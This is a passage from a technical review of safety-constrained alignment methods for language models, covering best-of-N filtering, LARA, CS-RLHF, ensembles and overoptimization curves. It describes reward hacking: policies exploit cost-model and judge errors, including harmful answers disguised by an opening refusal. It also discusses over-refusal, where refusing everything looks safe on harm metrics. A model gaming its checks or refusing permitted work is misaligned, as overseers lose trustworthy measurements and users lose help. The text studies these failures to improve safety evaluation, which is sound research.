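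The Beaver reward of the chosen answers rose with N, as expected. GPT-5 mini also scored these answers, giving low marks to unsafe or useless ones, and its scores fell as N grew. This second judge matters because the HarmBench classifier has its own weaknesses, such as the trouble judging stories that Eiras and colleagues found.

The increases are modest, and the rates remain far from the certainty that the theory predicts in the limit. With ShieldGemma, a harmful answer outscored every safe one in only 35% of cases where the pool contained both kinds. The ShieldGemma rates have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so a rise of 2.7 points is weak evidence by itself. However, all the rates exclude cases where the filter rejected every answer. With ShieldGemma, that happened 14.2% of the time at N = 1 and 1.3% at N = 256, so the number of harmful answers reaching users would have risen somewhat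 more than the rates suggest.

### Why the choice of reward model reversed the result

With Beaver, harmful answers in the pool were more likely than safe ones to get very high rewards, while with Skywork the safe answers extended further into the top of the reward range. Since nothing else changed, the difference must come from how the two models rank the same answers.

Wachi and colleagues do not investigate why the models rank them differently, but the Beaver model's training suggests a reason. It was trained on helpfulness rankings for which labellers were meant to ignore harm, so a complete answer to a dangerous question should score above a refusal. That is reasonable in Safe RLHF, where the cost model's score counts against the harmful answer. In constrained best-of-N, an answer that passes the filter faces no further penalty for harm, so the reward model ranks harmful answers the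 filter missed by helpfulness alone. A reward model trained on overall preferences would be more likely to score such answers lower, which could explain the Skywork result.

If so, developers can't judge the safety of such a system by testing the filter alone. Changing the reward model while keeping the same filter and answers halved the rate of harmful answers at N = 256. A good result at N = 256 also doesn't guarantee a good result at much larger N, because rare harmful answers with very high rewards might not have appeared among the first 256.

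### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

Wachi and colleagues propose a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes, which adapts a method that Huang and colleagues developed for ordinary best-of-N. It chooses at random among the accepted answers, with higher chances for those with higher rewards. Each answer gets a weight:

w = max( (r − m) / β, 0 )

Here r is the reward, limited to a fixed range so that no score can be extreme. The program sets m so that the weights average 1, and an answer's chance of selection is its weight divided by the number of accepted answers. The setting β controls how cautious the selection is, from almost uniform when β is large to almost the same as taking the highest reward when β is small.

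Suppose 100 answers pass the filter. One is harmful with a reward of 4, and the other 99 are safe with rewards of 1 each. Constrained best-of-N always returns the harmful answer. With β = 1, m is 0.03 and the harmful answer's weight is 3.97, so cPes returns it about 4% of the time. With β = 0.02, the safe answers' weights fall to zero, so cPes always returns the harmful one.

Let κ be the share of harmful answers among those that pass the filter, and S the difference between the maximum and minimum reward after the cut-off. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for any N:

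P(harmful answer returned) ≤ κ + √( (S/β) · κ · (1 − κ) )

A larger search therefore can't push the risk past this limit. Their proof also shows that no weight can exceed 1 + S/β, which gives a simpler limit of (1 + S/β) · κ. Whenever this simpler limit is below 1, it is also the tighter of the two. In the simulation, κ was 2.5% and S was 4. With β = 1, the first formula gives a limit of about 34% and the second gives 12.5%. The measured rate never exceeded 2.4% at that β, but with β = 0.02 it reached 15.2% at N = 8,192.

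The linear weights matter for this guarantee. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a similar method, soft best-of-N, which also has a setting that ranges from choosing uniformly at random to choosing the answer with the highest reward, but its weights grow exponentially with reward. In the example with 100 answers, soft best-of-N with weights of e^r would return the harmful answer about 17% of the time, compared with 4% under cPes. Huang and colleagues show that exponential weighting can fail to achieve their guarantee whatever setting developers choose.

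In the language-model test with Beaver, cPes kept the rate of harmful answers closer to that of random selection than constrained best-of-N did. With Skywork it did worse, returning harmful answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N. Skywork's highest-ranked answers were safer than average, so spreading the choice over lower-ranked ones made harmful answers more common. The method protects against a reward model that ranks harmful answers highly, but it increases harm when the reward model ranks them low.

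It also doesn't separate the harmful accepted answers from the safe ones. Even if β were large enough to make selection uniform, the procedure would still return a harmful answer with probability κ, which only a better filter can lower.

### Other ways to limit the search

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to individual answers, aiming to avoid unusual ones with uncertain rewards. Its results kept improving as N grew, while those of ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse. This method should help when a harmful answer gets a high reward because it is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. It may help less with a fluent, ordinary-looking answer to a dangerous question, which the Beaver reward model may score highly because it was trained to reward helpfulness.

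Developers can also stop searching once they have an acceptable answer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) points out that a reward model trained on pairs can only identify the least bad answer. Rho and Lee let labellers reject all the answers, which gives the reward a meaningful zero, much as the imaginary borderline answer does for the cost model in Safe RLHF. Their program samples answers in small batches, stops as soon as one scores above a threshold and can return nothing if none does.

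In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. The new method, set up for reliability, reduced these failures by 70%. Nobody has tested it on harmful requests, but stopping early should limit amplification because the program no longer searches for the highest possible reward. A harmful answer that clears the threshold in the first batch would still get through.

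### Selecting by reward minus cost

Instead of filtering answers, a program can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, calls its version LARA. It returns the answer with the highest r − λc and chooses λ in advance to meet a limit τ on the average cost. To find λ, it minimises this function:

g(λ) = β · average over prompts of ln( average over answers of exp( (r − λc)/β ) ) + λτ

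The slope of g is τ minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so the average cost equals the limit τ. A higher λ never raises this average cost, so a binary search will find the right λ. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To allow for chance variation, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled sets of prompts and chose a value near the top of the results. This took about two minutes.

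They then set a range of limits for Llama-3.2-3B, choosing among 20 answers each time. With λ at zero, the average cost was already −3.5. A limit of −4 required a λ of 0.6, −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17.4. No λ could meet −5, because selection can only choose among answers that the model already gives. At a λ of 17.4, one point of cost outweighs 17 points of reward, so the program returns more or less whichever answer has the lowest cost score, even if that score is a mistake.

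LARA and a filter handle the cost model's errors differently. A filter treats all accepted answers alike, so a clearly safe answer has no advantage over a harmful one that barely passes. LARA still deducts some points from the barely passing answer. But LARA has no cut-off, so, as in Safe RLHF, an answer that the cost model scores as harmful can still win if its reward is high enough. And if the cost model mistakenly gives a harmful answer the same low cost as a refusal, LARA gives both the same credit.

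The evidence that LARA reduces harm depends on which model judges the answers. According to the unified Beaver models, answers chosen with λ = 0 were very harmful, and the calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that left the model's weights unchanged. GPT-4o mini's scores for both hardly changed with λ.

GPT-4o mini's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. The researchers argue that GPT-4o mini mixes up the two qualities, so they recommend relying on the Beaver models. A judge that mixes up the two could miss a trade-off between them. But we would see the same pattern if a higher λ mostly lowered the learned cost without making the answers much safer. The cost model that LARA used for selection was trained on BeaverTails, which is closely related to the unified cost model's training data,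 so the two models may share errors. Human labels for answers chosen at different values of λ would help settle the question.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing among 500 answers from Alpaca-7B by a combined score, with λ fixed at 5, and by a hard limit on each answer. The combined score gave a lower average cost (−1.27 compared with 0.42), but the hard limit kept more answers within the limit (65.7% compared with 52.2%) and gave a higher average reward (7.78 compared with 6.04). The combined score made safe answers even safer, which lowered their reward, and left more of the other answers over the limit. Peng and colleagues found the same compensation in training.

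Ji and colleagues' method, InferenceGuard, builds answers in stages and continues only the most promising partial ones. It kept 91% of Alpaca-7B's answers and 100% of Beaver-v3's within the limit. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this kind of search could amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does. Their bounds don't cover it, because each stage depends on earlier scores. InferenceGuard's results can't show whether errors were amplified, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to decide which answers counted as safe.

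## Measuring when a lower modelled cost stops meaning less harm

Training against a cost model often makes a policy safer at first, but the modelled cost can keep falling after the harm has stopped falling. This makes it hard to know when to stop training. Researchers use an overoptimization curve to look for the point where the harm stops falling.

### How to draw the curve

The horizontal axis shows optimisation strength, such as the number of training steps, the KL divergence from the starting model or the N in best-of-N. One line shows the average learned score, and the other shows an independent measure of what the developers want. If the learned score keeps improving while the independent measure gets worse, further optimisation is making the model's outputs worse.

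The learned score takes almost no effort to plot, but human judgements are expensive. Suppose the true share of harmful answers rises from 3% to 5% between two saved versions of a policy. People would have to label about 1,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a model. Working at OpenAI, they defined an answer's true quality as its score from a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. The gold model ranked 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these rankings. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to draw the second line. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains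 that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to mimic real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

### Two formulas from 2022

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. Then, with natural logarithms:

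reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Both formulas rise, peak and then fall. The values of α and β differ between the two methods, and β gets smaller as the proxy gets larger.

The researchers chose the formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted. They settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to N = 60,000. The other formula, which uses a logarithm, is less secure. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. It fitted well, but a quadratic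 in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithm.

If the proxy were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later provided direct evidence for this. The researchers separated answers that contained only words plausible under the proxy's training data from answers that contained at least one implausible word. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving the first kind and 58.10% of those involving the second, and the second kind became more common as training went on.

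KL divergence is useful for plotting the results of one method but not for comparing methods. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, so even N = 60,000 gives a KL of only about 10. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more similar when they plotted the gold score against the proxy's score instead.

### An invented example for harm

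Suppose the reinforcement learning formula also described harm reduction, with R as the fall in real harm since the start of training. Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4. The benefit peaks where the slope is zero:

α − β · log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5

This gives a d of about 4.5 and a KL of about 20. The benefit falls to zero when log d = α/β = 2.5, at a KL of about 148. We assume the modelled cost falls by d points, since Bai and colleagues found that the learned score improved roughly in proportion to d during training.

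| KL divergence | Fall in modelled cost | Fall in real harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.8 |

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Between a KL of 20 and 148, safety as measured by the cost model would nearly triple while all of the real benefit disappeared. The peak in real benefit is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move it from a KL of 20 to about 106, so developers can't safely reuse a stopping point from somebody else's model.

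Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in rounds with a new reward model each time, as in Safe RLHF. If k rounds cover the same total distance d as a single round, the gold score is higher by β · d · log k. In the example, three rounds covering a total distance of 12.2 would reduce harm by about 5.4 instead of zero, because each round would stop just short of its own peak. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which may be optimistic for harm, since the Safe RLHF cost model became less accurate after the first round.

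### Which curves exist for harm

Nobody appears to have published a full curve of a Safe RLHF cost model's score against an independent measure of harm. The Safe RLHF team had both measures but did not compare them. Several later papers report only learned scores. Chittepu and colleagues plotted each answer's reward against its cost, both scored by models they had trained themselves. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) used PKU-SafeRLHF data to raise a learned safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 while meeting a limit on learned helpfulness. Such results show that the optimisation worked, but they can't show where a lower modelled cost stops meaning less harm.

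Researchers have good curves showing how proxy scores diverge from general quality. Dai, Chen and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, the same starting model as Safe RLHF, against proxy reward models of three sizes and used an eight-billion-parameter gold model as the independent measure. Under most of the standard methods they tested, the proxy score rose while the gold score eventually fell. They used preference data from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and left training with several reward models at once to future work.

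Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, drew similar curves on general instructions. They had no gold model for prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, so they instead tracked an index of how far the policy's answers had moved from the starting model's answers in their reward model's internal representation. Most of the answers that GPT-4 separately flagged as overoptimized were outliers in that representation. In a run on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as the outliers appeared.

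The follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turns this into a statistical test. It measures the share of answers that are unusually far from the starting model's, at a distance that fewer than 1% of the starting model's own answers would reach if they followed a bell curve. The test is easy to run as an alarm because it needs no new labels during training, but it detects unfamiliar answers rather than harmful ones. A starting model such as Alpaca-7B already gives many harmful answers, so a harmful answer of a familiar kind would not stand out. The 2024 instructions for GPT-4 also concentrated on excessive caution, disregard for the user's intent and meaningless repetition, none of which describes a fluent, harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe.

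Some earlier results come closer to a curve of harm against modelled cost, but none provides one. The crowdworker ratings of Anthropic's older assistant mix harm with evasiveness, LARA's comparison of different cost weights involved no training, and Lee and colleagues trained against a commercial judge instead of a cost model.

The gold-model method could fill the gap at moderate expense. Researchers could use a strong guard model to label a set of answers, train a small cost model on those labels, run Safe RLHF against it and plot both models' scores. This would show how much the cost model's errors matter, but not where the guard model's labels differ from people's judgments, a second source of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method leaves out.

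### Stopping before the turn

If developers knew where a score stops being useful, they could set training to keep the score from passing that point. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this for rewards that combine several learned models. It sets a limit for each model at the point where its score stops being useful, and Lagrange multipliers adjust the models' weights to keep each score within its limit. A cost model would need a floor as well as a ceiling, so the average cost might have to stay between −5 and −3, for example. Safe RLHF has no such floor, because a falling λ weakens the pressure to lower cost but never reverses it.

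Moskovitz and colleagues also found that correlation between the component models significantly affects where the turning points lie. Developers therefore can't find the turning point for the cost model alone and assume it will stay there once they add a reward model. One version of the method searches for the points during a single training run, but any search still needs an independent measure to detect when the outputs are getting worse.

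Keeping the learned score constant may not be enough either. When Dai, Chen and colleagues tested this method with a single reward model, the proxy score stayed near its limit, but the gold score kept changing. The same could easily happen with an average cost. Many policies have an average cost of −3, including ones in which very safe answers offset harmful ones, and training could shift from one to another without changing the average.

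A KL penalty is a simpler check on overoptimization, but the sources disagree about its effect. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, in that the policy moved less but its gold score at any given KL was no better. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL.

How much KL should developers allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that it depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the best possible gain is limited by:

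gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the useful budget, and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.3. A law of this form closely fitted their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, but those experiments concerned general quality. If it also holds for harm, delaying the turn by buying more labels of the same kind would be expensive.

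### How the judge's accuracy limits the damage

In Wang's experiments on school mathematics, policies exploited more accurate judges less. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and policy could explain this instead. The independent measure was simply whether the final answer was right. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then tracked the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that it accepted:

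fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR before training) / (1 − FPR before training)

A value of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did before training, and 1 means it accepts all of them. The table gives results for the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters. Accuracy here is the chance that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
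|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 76% | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

The larger judge in each family was more robust than the smaller one, but size alone doesn't reliably predict robustness, since the three largest judges ended with very different fooled fractions. Even the best judge accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers after training as before. An error rate measured before training, such as the one published for the first Safe RLHF cost model, can therefore be much lower than the rate after training, which is the one that matters.

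The evidence counts against the gap between policy and judge as the main cause. The half-billion-parameter policy was further behind its 3B judge than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was behind its 7B judge. If a wide gap protected the judge, the 3B judge should have lasted longer. Instead, its policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 in less than half as many steps as the larger policy and ended with a much higher fraction. This fits an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL. But Wang had only 12 pairings of policy and judge, too few to separate the two explanations formally. Only one of the judges was smaller than its policy, so the results provide little evidence about a policy that is much more capable than its judge.

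The accuracy of Wang's policies on new problems stayed flat or dropped, without the usual initial rise, while the judges accepted more and more of their answers. Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge's reward was responsible for that policy's failure to improve. A developer who waits for safety to rise and then fall could miss a case like this, where the learned score improves from the start but the real objective never does.

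Results recorded during training could also have given a false impression of progress. The policies' sampled answers became more accurate during training in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings that Wang checked, this was mostly because the random samples had become more like the answers that were already most likely under each policy. A fall in harmful answers during training could have the same cause, so developers should also test each version on new prompts with the sampling settings that users will get.

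### Why harm needs more than one curve

A curve that tracks only harm may never turn upward, because a policy can drive harm almost to zero by refusing everything. The Qwen team's guard-only policy would look excellent on such a curve.

Developers therefore need to plot at least three independent measures against the same axis: the share of harmful answers to dangerous prompts, the share of refusals to harmless ones, and helpfulness on ordinary requests. Suppose a new version of a policy reduces harmful answers to dangerous prompts from 4% to 3% but raises refusals of harmless prompts from 5% to 30%. If one request in 100 is dangerous and the test prompts are typical, then in every 10,000 requests the new version gives one fewer harmful answer and refuses 2,475 more harmless requests. A developer might still accept this if the harm were severe enough, but they could not have seen the extra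 refusals in either the modelled cost or the harm curve.

Combining harm, refusals and advice quality into one rating brings back the problem that led to separate reward and cost models. A fall in the rating could mean more harm, more refusals or worse advice, and each needs a different fix.

### When the measuring model shares the errors

An independent measure is useful only if its mistakes differ from the cost model's. Suppose 8% of a policy's answers are harmful halfway through training, with 6% plainly harmful and 2% disguised by an opening refusal, so that the cost model scores them as safe. By the end of training, plainly harmful answers have fallen to 2% but disguised ones have risen to 13%, so the total has nearly doubled to 15%.

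Suppose the measuring model catches all the plain harm. If it misses 90% of the disguised harm, the measured rate of harm falls from 6.2% to 3.3%. If it misses only 20%, the measured rate rises from 7.6% to 12.4%. Plain harm fell by 4 points and disguised harm rose by 11, so the model must catch more than 4/11, or about 36%, of the disguised harm for the measured rate to rise. Below that threshold, the measured rate falls even though total harm rose, and scoring more answers doesn't correct the error.

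Gao and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own method, since reward models tend to be correlated with one another. Lambert describes an alternative that needs only one preference dataset. Researchers split the dataset in half, train a language model against a reward model from one half, and test it with a reward model from the other. This can reveal errors that come from the particular examples in each half, but not a habit of the labellers, such as rewarding evasive answers, because both halves contain it.

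A general language model from another developer is likely to be more independent than a second cost model trained on the same labels, although such judges still share many blind spots. Its ratings also need checking. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate harmlessness, but the published instructions define scores of 0, 1 and 2 and then give 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers. Even Wang's simple program for checking final answers made errors. It had misread 17 of the 300 answers that it marked wrong and the judges accepted.

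The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. People would have to judge answers from several points in training to produce an overoptimization curve, and the sample should include answers that both the cost model and the measuring model pass. Otherwise people can correct false alarms but cannot find the harm that both models miss.

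Better judges may make this human check more important. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge fooled Llama little or no more than ordinary wrong answers did, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18. For answers that had fooled the two stronger judges, the fractions ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, although misread correct answers account for some of this. If cost models behave the same way, the harmful answers that get past a good one will also be the hardest for another model to catch.

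## Making the cost model harder to game

If a policy lowers its harm score by exploiting the cost model's mistakes, a more accurate cost model should give it fewer chances to do so. Researchers have tried new labels, groups of models, stronger judges for doubtful cases, training on answers that fool the model, and limits on how much of the text the model can use. They have tested new labels on a separate harmfulness model while a policy trained against it. For the other changes, most of the evidence comes from reward models for general quality, so we can't tell from it how much harm they would prevent.

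### Replacing rankings with labels

According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, from October 2025, the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to wording than to meaning. The paper proposes CS-RLHF, which drops the rankings and trains a classifier on answers labeled 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. The researchers started from Llama-2-7B-chat, retrained its top six layers and added an output layer that gives a probability of harm. The 2,500 training examples include harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and harmless answers that contain alarming words, such as lessons on ethical hacking.

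The harmless examples should weaken the link between individual words and labels. Without rankings, nothing forces the classifier to score one harmless answer above another. But the annotators marked anything that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. When a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, the reply labelled safe recommends calling a locksmith. The annotators might well have marked a realistic description as unsafe, so a policy trained on these labels could still give the novelist an unhelpful answer.

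The classifier did well on fixed data. The researchers trained one version on the Safe RLHF data and tested it on 1,000 answers from the same source, and it classified 97% of them correctly. It wrongly flagged 22 of the 466 harmless answers and missed eight of the 534 harmful ones. The original cost model reportedly flagged 422 of the harmless answers, but that figure is doubtful.

The classifier that the researchers used for training missed far more harm in new answers. It passed 786 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, and people judged 72 of those harmful. Even if all 214 flagged answers were harmful too, the classifier missed at least 25% of the harmful answers (72 of 286). The researchers then trained a policy against the classifier and tested it. The classifier passed 898 of the new policy's 1,000 answers, and people judged 56 of those harmful. That is fewer than the 72 from the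 Safe RLHF policy, but by the same calculation, the classifier missed at least 35% of the new policy's harmful answers (56 of 158).

On XSTest, the classifier also overrated the policy trained against it. That policy's combined score for harmless and harmful prompts was 0.964 from the classifier and 0.917 from people, while the Safe RLHF policy's was 0.911 from the classifier and 0.887 from people. Both gaps are small, but the gap for the policy trained against the classifier is about twice as large, as we would expect if training had exploited some of the classifier's errors.

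### What "certifiable" covers

CS-RLHF also replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed weight λ:

maximise: average of r − λ · max( average of c − τ, 0 )

The penalty applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold τ. Suppose every reward lies between −R and R. By the paper's theorem, if λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under this objective has an average cost of at most τ + ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.05, this guarantee requires λ to be at least 200.

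The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit earns an average reward of at least zero. Reward models often give negative scores, and without that assumption, λ must be twice as large for the same argument to work. In practice, the researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment. With a λ of 30 and rewards between −10 and 10, the corrected bound on the excess cost is 0.67. If τ is 0.5, the theorem would only limit the average cost to 1.17, which rules nothing out because the cost is a probability and can't exceed 1.

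Even a large λ would certify only the average cost. If 40% of a policy's answers were harmful with a cost of 1 and the rest had a cost of 0.1, the average would be 0.46, which is within a limit of 0.5. The theorem also takes the classifier's scores as given, so a harmful answer that the classifier scores at 0.05 counts as nearly harmless. It also describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. "Certifiable" therefore refers to the average learned cost of an ideal policy, not to the harm in any particular answer.

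A version for best-of-N sampling applies the penalty to each answer separately. If at least one candidate is within the limit and λ is large enough, the learned cost of the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most ε. The researchers tested this version with ten candidates for each of 80 prompts. A human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful, compared with 49 and 44 for Safe RLHF.

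The most informative experiment separates the new classifier from the new objective. People judged answers from four policies:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Each change helped, and together they helped more than expected from their separate gains. Changing only the cost model also raised the share of safe but unhelpful answers from 4.8% to 9.7%. With both changes, that share fell to 3.3%.

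These results conflict with Dai and colleagues' finding that a safety classifier's output worked much worse as a cost than their cost model. The classifiers and their training data differed, so both results could be right. The new classifier also had an advantage because the CS-RLHF test prompts came from the same collection as most of its training data.

In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts from that collection, people preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 59.5% of the time on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. They preferred it to SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate steps, only 51.9% of the time on harmlessness. CS-RLHF seems to improve on Safe RLHF, though probably by less than the four-policy experiment suggests.

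The fixed weight also has to be set correctly. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks still scored as unsafe. With a weight of 30, every answer scored as safe, but many had low rewards because training had also suppressed useful answers near the limit.

### Charging the highest of several costs

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. If the models make different mistakes, a policy that fools one may not fool the others.

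Suppose three cost models score an answer at −3, −2 and +4. The average is −0.33, which is below a limit of zero, so the answer passes. Under a pessimistic rule that uses the maximum score, +4, it fails. A compromise is to add a multiple of the standard deviation, which is about 3.1 here, to the average. The answer fails at +2.8 if one full standard deviation is added, but just passes at −0.02 if only a tenth is added.

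For rewards, pessimism means using a low estimate, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several methods that do this. The pessimistic constraint in Chittepu and colleagues' HC-RLHF protects only against an unlucky sample of answers, not against errors in its single cost model.

Taking the highest cost only makes sense if all the models' scores share the same zero point. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that two models trained on rankings can agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. The highest cost might then come from a model only because its scores are shifted upward. An ensemble of Safe RLHF cost models would avoid this problem because safety labels fix their zero point.

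No published work appears to test an ensemble of separate harmfulness cost models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of general reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers. Ensembles did better than single models, and they generalised best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of separate fine-tuning runs on one pretrained model. But some forms of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. Separate pretraining is expensive and developers usually fine-tune an existing model, so an ensemble of cost models would probably be of the kind that generalises less well. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute but whose members share even more. Some give one shared network several output layers, and others average the weights of several models into one.

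Disagreement between ensemble members is also a poor guide to quality on ordinary answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared disagreement with the score of a gold reward model and found a correlation of −0.05 on the starting model's own answers, but −0.70 on answers written to make the models disagree. Penalising disagreement on ordinary answers would therefore mostly add noise, and a pessimistic cost should help most once the policy has started producing unfamiliar answers.

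Miao and colleagues ran the test closest to harmfulness, training reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together. They trained policies against several kinds of ensemble and against their own reward model, InfoRM. GPT-4 then compared the answers the policies gave to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The table shows InfoRM's lead over each alternative (its win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points), so a smaller number is better for the alternative.

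| Alternative | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 57.9 | 66.6 | 68.2 | 62.6 |
| Several models with averaged weights | 49.8 | 42.6 | 47.5 | 56.5 |
| Average score | 47.5 | 26.7 | 35.5 | 50.3 |
| Average score with a penalty for disagreement | 41.0 | 31.1 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| Lowest score | 35.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| One ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | 15.0 | 7.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

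Every ensemble did better against InfoRM than a single reward model. Taking the lowest reward score, which is equivalent to taking the highest cost, was the best ensemble rule for the two Llama models, but averaging was better for the other two. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty (last row) did much better than any of the ensembles, and on two of the four models it beat InfoRM too. Developers who already use a KL penalty may gain less from an ensemble than the other rows suggest. GPT-4 judged overall quality instead of harm alone, so these results don't show how many harmful answers each method prevented.

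### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A strong language model that reasons before it answers is usually a better judge than a small reward model, but it is too slow to score every answer during training. Xu and colleagues send the strong model only the cases where their small model's score is uncertain.

Their small model reads two answers to a prompt and estimates how much better one is than the other. It divides its raw estimate by an uncertainty u:

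u = √( 1 + s · v )

Here v is larger when the pair is unlike the training data, and s is a scaling factor. The researchers leave uncertainty from disagreement among people out of u because a stronger judge can't remove it. When u exceeds a threshold, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead.

They trained the small model on 6,766 general preference pairs and tested it on fixed data from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The table compares sending the judge the most uncertain pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

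| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 42.5%, most uncertain | 91.6% | 90.0% |
| 42.5%, at random | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| All | 92.3% | 91.1% |

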